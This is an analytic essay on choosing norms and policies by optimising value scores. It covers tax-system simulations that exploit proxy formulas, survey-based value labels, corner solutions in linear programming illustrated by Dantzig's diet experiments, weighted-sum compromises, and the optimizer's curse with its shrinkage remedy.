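The table gives the four tax systems that the searches found. The last two come from searches that combined the two values.

| What the search maximised | Tax rates, poorest group to richest (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest group to richest (%) | Chance of detection | Fine | Equality | Fairness |
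|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | -0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The worse of the two | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The system that maximises equality is close to a flat tax with equal payouts. If everyone pays 27% and receives the same payout, the gap between any two honest taxpayers shrinks by 27% at every step. Two people who start 50 units apart are about 2 units apart after ten steps.

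An evader who escapes detection pays nothing and still collects the payout, which is worth a little over a quarter of the average wealth. Three escapes in a row, which happen about one time in six, add roughly four fifths of the average wealth to what an evader has, while the wealth of honest taxpayers barely changes. In the run that Montes and Sierra plotted, most of the evaders finished as the richest people in the society.

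The equality score barely reflects this, because evaders are only 5% of the population. If the 190 honest agents had 50 units each and the ten evaders had 100 each, equality would still score 0.91, which is high enough to stop the search.

The fairness score of −0.28 means that on average 36% of the evaders finish in the poorest group, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This is probably because the system sends evaders to both ends of the wealth distribution. Those caught recently have paid more than anyone else and fall just below a tightly clustered middle group, while those who have escaped for a few steps rise well above it.

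In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, an earlier version of the work, Montes and Sierra (2021) described the formulas as proxies and discussed the rich evaders. They wrote that this result "clearly goes against our sense of what a fair tax code should produce", and that their fairness formula does not explicitly capture it. The search achieved its only objective, equality, so the failure lies in what that objective left out. The search also stopped at the first system above 0.9, so there may be other tax systems that are nearly as equal and much harder on evaders.

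### Fairness, by closing off the poorest group

The system that maximises fairness gets about 97% of the evaders into the poorest group. One might expect it to do this with strict policing and heavy fines, but its detection rate and fine are close to those of the equality system. It works through the taxes and payouts, which apply to everyone:

1. An evader who escapes detection keeps their wealth, collects a payout, and rises into the top two groups.
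2. Those groups owe 72% and 66% of their wealth at every step. A caught evader owes the fine as well, which brings the bill to more than they own, so they lose everything.
3. The evader falls into the poorest group, whose 40 members share 2% of the fund. The 40 members of the middle group share 42%, so each of them gets 21 times as much.
4. With almost no money coming in, the evader has no way to climb out.

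Montes and Sierra explain the system in much the same way. It takes money from the top groups, where undetected evaders gather, and moves it to the middle, where most people are honest. The total loss in the second step follows from their published rates, though they don't point it out.

The poorest group always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the people this system traps there have always paid their taxes. Montes and Sierra report that it impoverishes many law-abiding agents and leaves most of them in the lower half of the wealth range. The fairness formula contains no term for honest agents, so their losses don't lower the fairness score.

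This case is closer to a specification exploit than the case of the rich evaders. The equality system does produce equality, but the fairness system gets its high score partly by starving a group that is mostly innocent, which few people would call fair. Montes and Sierra describe the damage as collateral harm and don't say whether they would reject the system because of it.

### Multiplying the scores

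Montes and Sierra's first remedy is to multiply the two scores, so that a tax system needs a good score on both. They reverse the sign when both scores are negative, because the product would otherwise be positive. The best system scores 0.66 on the combined measure, with 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness.

The 0.66 may be slightly too high. The two separate scores, 0.71 and 0.88, multiply to about 0.62, and another calculation in the paper also points to a figure just above 0.6. The difference doesn't affect the comparison with the other systems, and the two scores are a clear improvement on 0.95 and −0.28.

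Multiplying the scores has a flaw that Montes and Sierra do not mention. When one score is negative, raising the other lowers the product. With no norms in force, equality scores 0.34 and fairness scores −0.59, so the product is about −0.20. Raising equality to 0.95 without changing fairness would lower the product to −0.56. The search avoided this problem because some of the available tax systems had two positive scores. If no available rule could make fairness positive, the search would maximise the product by pushing equality towards 0.

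The winning tax rates would also be unlikely to pass in any real legislature. The second-poorest group pays 79% of its wealth at every step, while the richest pays 59%. Neither formula measures how the burden falls on honest people. The simulated agents don't respond to taxes either, so nobody hides wealth or stops earning to avoid the 79% rate. Montes and Sierra expect the best system to change once agents can decide for themselves whether to comply.

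### Maximising the worse score

The second remedy is to maximise whichever score is lower. This produces a tax system that scores 0.74 on both equality and fairness. Equality is 0.03 higher than when maximising the product, but fairness is 0.14 lower, and Montes and Sierra concede that this is arguably not much of an improvement.

The plot of final wealth gives another reason for doubt. This system splits the population into two clusters, one above 50 units and one below, with all the evaders in the lower one. The equality score of 0.74 does not reflect this split. A society of two equally large classes, one 70% richer than the other, would get the same score, and so would many societies with no class divide.

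Equal scores also don't mean that the two values are equally well served. With no norms in force, equality scored 0.34 and fairness scored −0.59. A score of 0.74 therefore covers about 61% of the distance to a perfect 1 for equality, but about 84% for fairness. Which value counts as worse served depends on how the designer scaled the formulas, much as the meaning of a weight depends on the range of outcomes it covers.

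The rule also leaves out priorities, so a country that puts equality far above fairness gets the same tax system as a country with the opposite ranking. The same happens when researchers use this kind of rule to combine different people's views. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* that when the rule minimises the disagreement of whoever is furthest from the merged result, the weights given to different people drop out of the formula.

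A rule that protects the worst-served person can leave most other people less satisfied. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, warn that it risks ignoring the majority, and recommend it for cases such as wheelchair access, where a decision matters greatly to a few people. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, compared rules for merging people's values, using data from 876 participants in a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy. When the rule protected the worst-served person, satisfaction with the merged values was similar across participants, but most were less satisfied than under the researchers' own method, which let people with similar values form separate groups.

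A value can't complain when a designer leaves it out, as a person can when a rule serves them badly. Maximising the lower of the equality and fairness scores protects those values as the formulas define them, but it does not help the honest agents in the poorest group.

### Can diagnostics catch the problem?

Montes and Sierra provide two diagnostic tools and advise designers to use them to revise the norms or formulas and search again until the results are satisfactory.

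One tool is *compatibility*, the lowest score that a tax system gets on any of the values. It is −0.28 for the equality system and 0.60 for the fairness system. It is easy to calculate and immediately shows that pursuing equality leaves fairness with a negative score, whereas pursuing fairness raises equality from 0.34 to 0.60. But the fairness system looks fairly harmless by this measure, which covers only values that already have a formula.

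The other tool is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. A norm's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that norm is added, taken over every order in which the four norms can be added one at a time.

| Norm | Credit in the equality system | Credit in the fairness system | Credit in the product system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
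| Payouts | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

In the fairness column, payouts get as much credit as detection or fines, although payouts affect all 200 agents and the other two affect only evaders. A designer who expected fairness to come from punishing evaders would have good reason to investigate this result.

The zero for taxes in the last column is harder to interpret. Taxes supply most of the money that the payout norm distributes, so they can hardly be irrelevant. They probably help in some combinations of norms and hurt in others, since taxing people without detecting evaders makes the evaders richer relative to everyone else. Montes and Sierra prove that a zero shows that a norm is irrelevant only if adding norms never lowers the score, and they found that this condition fails for the product system.

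Their other defence is that the model is a toy, which they say is meant only to illustrate the method and not to reflect actual tax policy. That is a fair answer to objections about the 79% tax rate, but a weaker one on proxies, because a toy model is where the problem should be easiest to spot. This one has two values, twelve numbers and a population small enough to plot, with the evaders marked in red. The plots did much to reveal the rich evaders and the poor taxpayers, but a plot helps only if somebody already knows which group to mark.

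Revision is also harder than it sounds. Montes and Sierra had identified the gap in their fairness formula by 2021, but their 2022 paper uses the same formula and adds two ways of combining it with the equality formula. A more direct repair might score the evaders' average rank, so that a rich evader counts for more than a middling one, and add a term for honest agents in poverty. Each repair is easy once someone has described the problem, and later sections discuss what theory predicts when nobody has.

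### When permissiveness opposes permission

Survey answers can also serve as proxies. Serramia and colleagues tested their 2023 program on 2017 answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic to the European Values Study, a long-running survey of attitudes across Europe. For each country, the program had to choose whether to permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples, and whether to permit or prohibit divorce when justified.

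The two values were religion and permissiveness. Serramia and colleagues divided the respondents in each country by whether they considered religion important in their lives. Those who did represented religion, and those who didn't represented permissiveness. Each value's weight was the size of its group. To judge adoption, the researchers took each group's average response to the statement that same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, and rescaled it to a range from −1 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

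| Country | Religious share | Adoption, judged by "religion" | Adoption, judged by "permissiveness" | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Albania | 72% | -0.64 | -0.58 | -0.62 | -0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 22% | -0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The program recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. But in Albania, permission to adopt scores −0.58 on the value called permissiveness. The researchers measured permissiveness there by the average opinion of people who don't consider religion important, who aren't necessarily permissive. In Albania, such people mostly disagree that same-sex couples make equally good parents.

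Serramia and colleagues noticed that Swedish "religion" is more favourable to both actions than Albanian "permissiveness". They take this as evidence that societies interpret the same values differently, and that a program must therefore be given each society's interpretation as well as its ranking. Interpretations can differ in this way. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of respect at a funeral, which calls for black clothes in some cultures and white in others. But both groups of mourners are trying to show respect, and nothing in the survey suggests that the non-religious Albanians were trying to be permissive. In a footnote, Serramia and colleagues consider calling the value secularism, which would have fitted the question better.

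The problem extends beyond Albania. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used the same labels for 36 countries, which they sorted into two groups by similarity of values. In one group, same-sex adoption has a score of −0.38 for permissiveness. They also report that the countries leaning towards religiosity view both divorce and same-sex adoption more favourably than those leaning towards permissiveness. This seems to conflict with the Swedish and Albanian figures, so the two groups' labels may have been swapped by mistake.

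### The values cancel out

The weights in this example are the sizes of the groups, and the judgements are the groups' average answers. Multiplying each average by its group's size and adding the results gives the average for the whole population. So, apart from small differences in who answered which question, the score for permitting adoption is the country's average answer to the parenting question, regardless of how people are sorted into religious and permissive camps.

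Other weights would not have changed the decision in Sweden or Albania either, because both values favour adoption in Sweden and both oppose it in Albania.

The survey question matters far more. People can doubt that same-sex couples are equally good parents and still think the law should let them adopt. The mismatch between the question and the rule is worse for divorce. The survey asked how far divorce can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and the Albanian score corresponds to an average answer of about 4.2. Because this is below the midpoint, the program recommends prohibiting divorce *when justified*. But someone who answers 4 thinks divorce is sometimes justified, and can consistently want it to be legal in exactly those cases.

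Serramia and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and note that the method would still apply if some of their assumptions needed changing. The arithmetic would still work, but the resulting law could be different. The Czech score for adoption, for example, is so close to zero that a small change in the assumptions could change the law.

The Czech score is 0.22 × (−0.09) + 0.78 × 0.12, or about 0.07. If *p* is the religious share of the population and each group's opinion stays the same, the score is

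−0.09*p* + 0.12(1 − *p*) = 0.12 − 0.21*p*

This reaches zero when *p* is 0.12 / 0.21, or about 57%. Above that share, the program would recommend banning adoption by same-sex couples, even though nobody's opinion of these couples had changed.

The choice of weights also matters. Under the doubling rule from the same paper, the value held by the larger group would have a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1. Permitting adoption would then score 0.15 when permissiveness has the larger group and −0.06 when religion does, so the law would change when 50% of the population is religious instead of 57%. In a country that was 53% religious, the two rules would produce opposite laws from the same survey.

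An average can also hide disagreement. A score of 0.12 among non-religious Czechs could mean that most mildly agree with the statement, or that 56% strongly agree and 44% strongly disagree. Abia Alonso and colleagues caution that when people hold opposed views, the merged judgement may be one that nobody shares. They suggest splitting a disputed value into separate ones, such as personal security and public security in a debate about guns, or letting people with similar views form their own groups. Splitting would make the labels more accurate, but under the doubling rule it could also inflate their total weight, as splitting safety did at the border.

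## Why do solvers so often return extreme policies?

In the survey example, the program could only permit or prohibit each action, so no moderate law was available. Many other policies, such as budgets and tax rates, can be set to any amount within the constraints, but solvers still often choose zero or the maximum allowed. The simulated tax systems mostly avoided this because their scores came from a simulation in which taxes, payouts and fines interacted in complicated ways. Extremes are much more common when the objective is a simple sum, as in norm selection.

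### A linear program with two foods

*Linear programming* is a method for choosing amounts when the objective and all the constraints are linear, meaning that each extra unit adds the same amount. For example, the tenth bag of flour costs as much as the first and contains as many calories. The mathematician George Dantzig formulated the method in 1947 while working on planning for the US Air Force. Dantzig recalls in *Linear Programming* (2002) that planners had until then had no explicit objective and followed ground rules issued by whoever was in charge. He replaced those rules with a formula to minimise or maximise. Norm selection uses a formula of this kind to choose the rules themselves.

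Wallingford and Masters (2025), in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. A woman needs at least 18 milligrams of iron and 700 micrograms of vitamin A a day. A serving of black beans costs 36 cents and contains 2.71 milligrams of iron. A serving of butternut squash costs 51 cents and contains 0.98 milligrams of iron and 745 micrograms of vitamin A. If *x* is the number of servings of beans and *y* the number of servings of squash, the problem is to minimise

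0.36*x* + 0.51*y*

subject to these constraints:

- 2.71*x* + 0.98*y* ≥ 18 (iron)
- 745*y* ≥ 700 (vitamin A)
- *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0

On a graph with beans on one axis and squash on the other, each constraint is a straight line with the allowed diets on one side of it. Together the lines enclose a region with straight edges and corners.

Suppose we start inside this region, with 7 servings of beans and 2 of squash, for $3.54. This diet has more iron than it needs, so we can cut the beans to 5.92 servings, which brings the iron down to exactly 18 milligrams, the cost to $3.15, and us to an edge of the region. Removing a serving of squash saves 51 cents, and replacing its iron takes 13 cents' worth of beans, so each serving we swap saves 38 cents. Prices are constant, so every swap saves the same amount, and we keep swapping until the vitamin A falls to its minimum. We are then at the corner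 where the two constraints meet, with 6.30 servings of beans and 0.94 of squash, for $2.75.

From any other admissible diet, similar moves lead to a corner that costs no more. Sometimes every diet on an edge costs the same, including the one at the corner, as would happen here if squash cost 13 cents a serving. So if a problem like this has a best answer, at least one best answer is at a corner. A best answer at a corner is called a *corner solution*.

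The cheapest diet also has only 878 calories, less than half of what the woman needs. Wallingford and Masters left out energy on purpose, and they then add an energy constraint and a third food, corn flour, to fix this.

### Why most of the amounts are zero

The corner in the bean and squash problem contains some of each food, so it doesn't look extreme. Corners become extreme when there are many more options than constraints.

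With two foods, a corner is a point where two constraints hold exactly, and with 77 foods it is a point where 77 do. If there are nine nutrients to provide, at most nine of those 77 can be nutrient requirements. The other constraints, at least 68 of them, must be the ones that keep a food's amount from being negative. When one of these holds exactly, the amount of that food is zero, so a diet at a corner leaves out at least 68 of the 77 foods.

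*The Diet Problem Revisited* (Bassi, 1976) gives an example of this pattern, using 117 foods from Illinois supermarkets and 16 nutritional requirements. The cheapest diet contained seven foods, and two thirds of its weight was flour. It met seven requirements exactly and exceeded the other nine, providing 308% of the required vitamin B12. The 110 unused foods and the seven requirements met exactly add up to 117, the number of foods available.

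The same count applies to public spending. A linear program that divides one budget among 50 programmes, with no other constraints, has a best answer that gives all the money to a single programme.

### From cheap flour to 500 gallons of vinegar

The economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest adequate diet in *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945), before linear programming existed. As Bassi explains, he first removed any food that gave less of every nutrient per dollar than some other food. He then used trial and error, because "there does not appear to be any direct method" of finding the minimum. His diet consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, and cost $39.93 a year at August 1939 prices.

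In 1947 Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards used Stigler's data to test the simplex method, Dantzig's procedure for solving linear programs by moving from corner to corner. Dantzig (1990) reports in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 working days in total. The diet they found cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's, and replaced his evaporated milk with beef liver.

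Neither diet accounts for taste. According to Dantzig, Stigler complained in a footnote that official low-cost diets cost twice as much as his, which infuriated a nutritionist at the Department of Agriculture. The official diets probably cost more partly because they included meals that people would be willing to eat.

In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor advised him to lose weight, and he decided to use a computer to plan his meals. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and entered data on more than 500 foods. He wanted to feel full rather than save money, so he maximised the weight of the food, excluding its water. His wife, Anne, agreed to cook whatever meals resulted.

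1. The first menu was odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as containing no water, so all of its weight counted towards feeling full. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.
2. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that "most people had enough sense not to consume too much". Dantzig set a limit of three cubes.
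3. Then came two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital, and the model got a limit on bran.
4. The following menu was almost the same, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran.

Anne then took the ideas she liked from the menus and put him on a diet of her own. He lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig told this as a funny story almost forty years later, and his figure for the vinegar may be exaggerated. The 500 gallons would fit within 1,500 calories only if vinegar had less than one calorie per litre. The 200 bouillon cubes are easier to believe, since they would fit at up to 7.5 calories each.

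### Constraints that nobody thought to write down

Dantzig says that his limit on bouillon cubes was the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. He found that he needed the limit by seeing what happened without it. He and the doctor both knew that too much salt was dangerous, but neither had thought to specify a limit in the diet. People who follow dietary advice fill in such gaps without noticing, but a solver uses only the written constraints, so these have to include every piece of common sense that affects the answer.

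Dantzig's repairs were also narrow. He limited bouillon cubes, but a limit on salt would have covered every salty food. When he limited bran, the solver switched to molasses because the objective still rewarded dry weight, which is a poor proxy for feeling full. Wallingford and Masters use broader constraints in their full exercise, with 21 lower bounds and 16 upper bounds on nutrients and energy. They say that early diet models often produced extreme quantities of a few foods because they had only a few lower bounds. Their model produces a list of familiar foods that students can imagine eating, although the list still falls short of official dietary guidelines in other ways.

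A cap can also determine the answer. In an example from the NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, the cheapest combination of three foods is 1.94 servings of corn, 10 of milk and 10 of bread. Milk and bread are at their upper limits, so whoever chose the limits set those amounts. If a government caps every programme at 60% of the budget to avoid an extreme result, it should expect the solver to give one programme exactly 60%.

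It helped that Dantzig planned to follow the diet himself. His colleague Ray Fulkerson found this strange, because people normally solve such models to make schedules for others. Dantzig could reject a menu within minutes and run a corrected model the next day. Errors such as 200 bouillon cubes were also easy to see, whereas he might have followed a diet with 30% too much salt for years without noticing. In this respect an extreme answer is useful, because it reveals a missing constraint that a slightly bad answer would hide.

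Faster computers and better algorithms don't solve this problem. Stigler's diet took the clerks 120 working days. According to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), it took an IBM 701 12 minutes in 1953 and an ordinary PC less than a second by 2000. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming (Kalai, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). With the best earlier methods, the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The new algorithm removes that dependence, but given Dantzig's data, it would still include the vinegar in his diet.

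### One hundred units and two programmes

Suppose a city has 100 units of money to divide between two programmes. Its analysts estimate that the first produces 1.01 units of benefit for each unit of money, and the second produces 1.00. The objective is to maximise

1.01*a* + 1.00*b*

where *a* and *b* are the amounts spent and add up to 100. Moving one unit from the second programme to the first always gains 0.01, so the solver moves all of them. The first programme gets 100 units and the second gets nothing.

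Giving the whole budget to the first programme yields a total score of 101, while an even split would yield 100.5. The city therefore closes the second programme for a gain of half a percent. If a new study lowers the first programme's score from 1.01 to 0.99, the whole budget moves to the second.

The cause is the assumption that the hundredth unit does as much good as the first. Most programmes have diminishing returns, because they help the easiest or most urgent cases first. One simple way to represent this is to use the square root of the amount spent:

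1.01√*a* + 1.00√*b*

Now a programme that gets four times as much money produces only twice the benefit. At the best split, one more unit must add the same benefit in either programme, because otherwise moving money between them would raise the total. The extra benefit per unit is 1.01 / (2√*a*) in the first and 1.00 / (2√*b*) in the second. Setting these equal gives √*a* = 1.01√*b*, so *a* is 1.0201 times *b*. The first programme gets about 50.5 units and the second about 49.5. If the first score then falls to 0.99, only about one unit moves from the first programme to the second.

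The returns don't have to diminish nearly this fast to change the answer.

| Benefit from spending *s* units | Doubling the money multiplies the benefit by | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| score × *s* | 2 | 100 to 0 |
| score × *s* to the power 0.99 | 1.99 | 73 to 27 |
| score × *s* to the power 0.9 | 1.87 | 52.5 to 47.5 |
| score × √*s* | 1.41 | 50.5 to 49.5 |

It would be very hard to tell the first two rows apart using data on real programmes, but the second programme closes in one and gets more than a quarter of the budget in the other. When two scores are this close, the assumption of constant returns affects the result much more than the scores do.

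Dantzig faced this objection when he first presented linear programming to a large audience of economists and statisticians. The statistician Harold Hotelling objected that "we all know the world is nonlinear". The mathematician John von Neumann answered for Dantzig that he had stated his axioms, and that people should use the method only if their application satisfies them. Dantzig later conceded that the world is nonlinear, but pointed out that linear inequalities can approximate most of the curves that planners need.

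For example, the city could split each programme into two stages, with the first 40 units earning the full score and any further units earning 80% of it. A linear program would fill the first stage of both programmes, then put the remaining 20 units into the first programme, where they earn 0.808 each instead of 0.80. The final split would be 60 to 40. This is still a corner solution, but adding the stages has given the feasible region a corner at a sensible split.

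A curved objective can also give an extreme answer. Some projects have increasing returns, at least up to a point, because a half-built bridge, for example, is useless. If benefits rise with the square of the money spent, it is again best to put everything into one programme, even if the two programmes have the same score.

### Compromises that no weights can reach

Diminishing returns can't help if a legislature has to choose one of three bills and can't pass a fraction of any of them. Suppose the bills have these scores for liberty and safety:

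| Bill | Liberty | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

C is a compromise, and neither of the others beats it on both values. Many people would choose it over a bill that does nothing for one of the two. But a weighted sum will never select it. If liberty has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, A totals *w*, B totals 1 − *w* and C totals 0.45 whatever the weights are. The larger of *w* and 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so A or B wins. Someone who tried a thousand weights might wrongly conclude that no compromise was available.

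Das and Dennis (1997) explain this geometrically in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. If we plot each bill as a point, with liberty on one axis and safety on the other, maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the top right until it touches a point. The weights set the ruler's angle. C lies behind the line from A to B, so the ruler touches A or B first at every angle.

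Das and Dennis also show that compromises can be hard to find even when some weights lead to them, because evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced answers. If C scored 0.55 on both values, it would win only when *w* was between 0.45 and 0.55. The doubling rule in norm selection gives two ranked values weights of 2 and 1, which makes *w* either 2/3 or 1/3, so a bill with equal scores on both values would need more than 2/3 on each to beat the extremes.

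Rejecting C, as the weighted sum does, makes sense if A and B can be mixed and averages are what matter. Tossing a coin between A and B gives each value an average of 0.5, which is better than C's 0.45. Alternating between them would do the same, if each bill produced its full benefit while in force. But a country that passes one law for a generation gets either A or B, and scores 0 on one of its values.

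Maximising the worse score or the product of the scores would select C, but both rules have the flaws that appeared in the tax simulation. Another option is to maximise the weighted sum of the scores' square roots, so that the first gains for a value count for more than later ones. C then totals 0.67 whatever the weights are and wins when *w* is between 0.33 and 0.67. This keeps the weights, so a country can still put one value ahead of the other.

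Norm selection also excludes moderate rules for a separate reason, which is that the 2023 formula gives a permission only a fraction of the matching duty's score. Suppose a duty, a permission and a prohibition are all candidates, only one can be in force, and the same fraction applies to every value. The permission can at best tie with the duty if the duty's total is positive, and if that total is negative, the prohibition's is positive and the prohibition wins. The permission can therefore win outright only if something else rules out the stricter norms. In the survey example, Sweden got permission to divorce when justified because the only alternative on the list was a ban. A duty to divorce would have scored at least as well under the same formula.

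### When is an extreme answer right?

Sometimes the linear assumption is true, or close enough. A small charity that adds money to a very large vaccination campaign won't use up the good opportunities, so its last pound does about as much good as its first. It makes sense for that charity to give everything to the best campaign, even if that campaign is only slightly better than the next. Some harms also have no safe or useful amount, so a complete ban is sensible.

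An extreme answer can also be fine if nobody intends to carry it out. Wallingford and Masters describe how researchers and international agencies use least-cost diets to set poverty lines and track the price of healthy food. These uses depend mainly on the diet's cost, which is often much more stable than the choice of foods. In Stigler's problem, replacing milk with liver changed the annual cost by only 0.6%.

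Anyone who gets an extreme policy can compute how much the total would fall under a more moderate one. In the city's budget, an even split lowers the total by only 0.5%, so any omitted benefit of splitting worth more than that would reverse the decision. The second programme might serve people whom the first can't reach, or keep trained staff that the city will need later. If an even split lowered the total by 40%, the case for the extreme policy would be much stronger, because only a much larger omission would reverse the decision. This check relies on the written objective, so it can't detect a score that is badly wrong. Investors have had similar trouble with extreme portfolios, where small errors in the estimates can have large effects.

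If something is missing from the model, the best repair depends on why people object to the answer. A limit on salt is right for bouillon cubes because too much salt is dangerous. A limit would be an odd way to deal with boredom, which builds up gradually as someone eats the same meal repeatedly. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* (Balintfy, 1979) instead puts boredom into the objective by making people's liking for a food depend on how much of it they eat and how often.

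The curve needs evidence too, because a convenient formula can produce moderation that nobody has justified. With square roots, every programme with a positive score gets some money, however bad it is, because the square root rises so steeply near zero. A programme scoring 0.1 against a rival's 1.00 would still get about 1 unit out of 100. Balintfy proposed estimating the curves from data on what people like to eat, which takes more work than choosing a square root but gives the planner a reason to believe the result.

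## Does the solver pick out the mistakes in the scores?

Scores can mislead a solver even when nobody has slanted them. If the scorers' errors average out to zero, the average of all their scores will be close to the true average. But the highest score will usually be too high, because a norm is more likely to rank first if someone has overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and worked out how large it can be.

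### Ten equally good norms

Suppose ten norms conflict with each other, so only one can be in force, and each has a true promotion score of 0.3. Someone estimates the scores with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 0.1 and 0.5. The solver picks the norm with the highest estimate.

Smith and Winkler calculate that the highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. Here the standard deviation is 0.2, so the winning norm's estimate is on average about 0.31 too high. Its average estimate is therefore 0.61, about twice its true score. The overstatement would average 0.11 with two norms and about 0.65 with a thousand.

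Ten equally good norms are the worst case, because even perfect estimates couldn't tell them apart. If three norms have true scores one standard deviation apart, the solver picks the best one 73% of the time and overstates the winner by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 if the three are equal. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. Smith and Winkler corrected the figure in 2007, but the old one still appears in later work, such as Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).

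The effect doesn't depend on the bell curve. Compare the norm the solver picks with the norm that is truly best:

1. The picked norm's true score is no higher than the best norm's true score.
2. The picked norm's estimate is no lower than the best norm's estimate.
3. So the picked norm's estimate exceeds its true score by at least as much as the best norm's estimate exceeds its own.
4. The best norm's estimate is right on average, so the picked norm's estimate is, on average, either right or too high.

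Errors that all the norms share don't add to the solver's tendency to pick overrated norms. If a scorer overrates all ten norms by the same amount, their ranking stays the same.

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

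### When does the choice get worse?

A choice can be good even if its estimated value is inflated. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the person optimising may be making the best decisions the information allows, and that the mistake is believing the predicted total. In the example above, all ten norms are equally good, so the solver's pick is as good as any other.

The choice itself can be worse when some estimates are less accurate than others. A norm that nobody understands well can get a very high or very low score by accident. The very low scores do no damage because the solver doesn't choose those norms, but it does choose the ones with very high scores. A solver that uses only the scores will therefore tend to favour the norms that people understand least.

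Norm selection has a further problem, because the solver adds every compatible norm with a positive total. Imagine 1,000 norms with no conflicts, all truly worth 0, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. About half will have a positive estimate by chance. The solver puts those norms in force and reports a combined total of about 80, but the true total is 0, so a society would have about 500 new rules to follow for no net benefit.

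### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value we would have expected before seeing it. We can derive how far to move it.

Let *m* be the average true score of norms of this kind, and *τ* the standard deviation of their true scores. Let *y* be the estimate for one norm, and *s* the standard deviation of its error. We want the fraction *b* that brings

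corrected score = *m* + *b*(*y* − *m*)

as close as possible to the truth. Suppose the norm's true score is *m* + *d* and the error is *e*, so that *y* − *m* = *d* + *e*. The corrected score then misses the truth by *b*(*d* + *e*) − *d*, which equals *be* − (1 − *b*)*d*. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the average squared miss is

*b*²*s*² + (1 − *b*)²*τ*²

This is smallest where its derivative, 2*bs*² − 2(1 − *b*)*τ*², is zero, which gives

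*b* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

If the scorers make no errors, *b* is 1 and the estimate stays as it is. If the errors are as large as the true differences between norms, *b* is 1/2 and the estimate moves halfway to the average. In the example with ten equal norms, *τ* is 0, so every corrected score is 0.3 and the overstatement disappears.

When the true scores and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected score is also the average true score of all norms with that estimate, so the correction still works after the solver has picked a winner. As long as the errors are independent, knowing that a norm's estimate was the highest of ten adds no information about its true score beyond what the estimate already gives.

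The correction can also change which norm scores highest. Suppose *m* and *τ* are both 0.2. A poorly understood norm has an estimate of 0.8 with an error of 0.3, and a familiar one has an estimate of 0.6 with an error of 0.1. For the first norm, *b* is 0.04 / 0.13, or about 0.31, and the corrected score is 0.38. For the second, *b* is 0.8 and the corrected score is 0.52, so the familiar norm now scores higher.

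### What the correction needs to know

Using the formula requires knowing the average true score, the spread of true scores and the size of the error in each estimate. If the errors are expected to be related, it also requires knowing how they are related. Ben-Haim's main objection to the remedy is that it is unclear where these probabilities would come from.

Companies that run many experiments can estimate them from their own records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for product changes. Changes that look good enough to launch tend to have inflated results, and shrinking those results reduced the bias in simulations and real tests. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system for improving the instructions given to language models, and applies the formula above to each winning change. The noise in its measurements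 was larger than the true differences between changes, so the correction removed much of the apparent gain.

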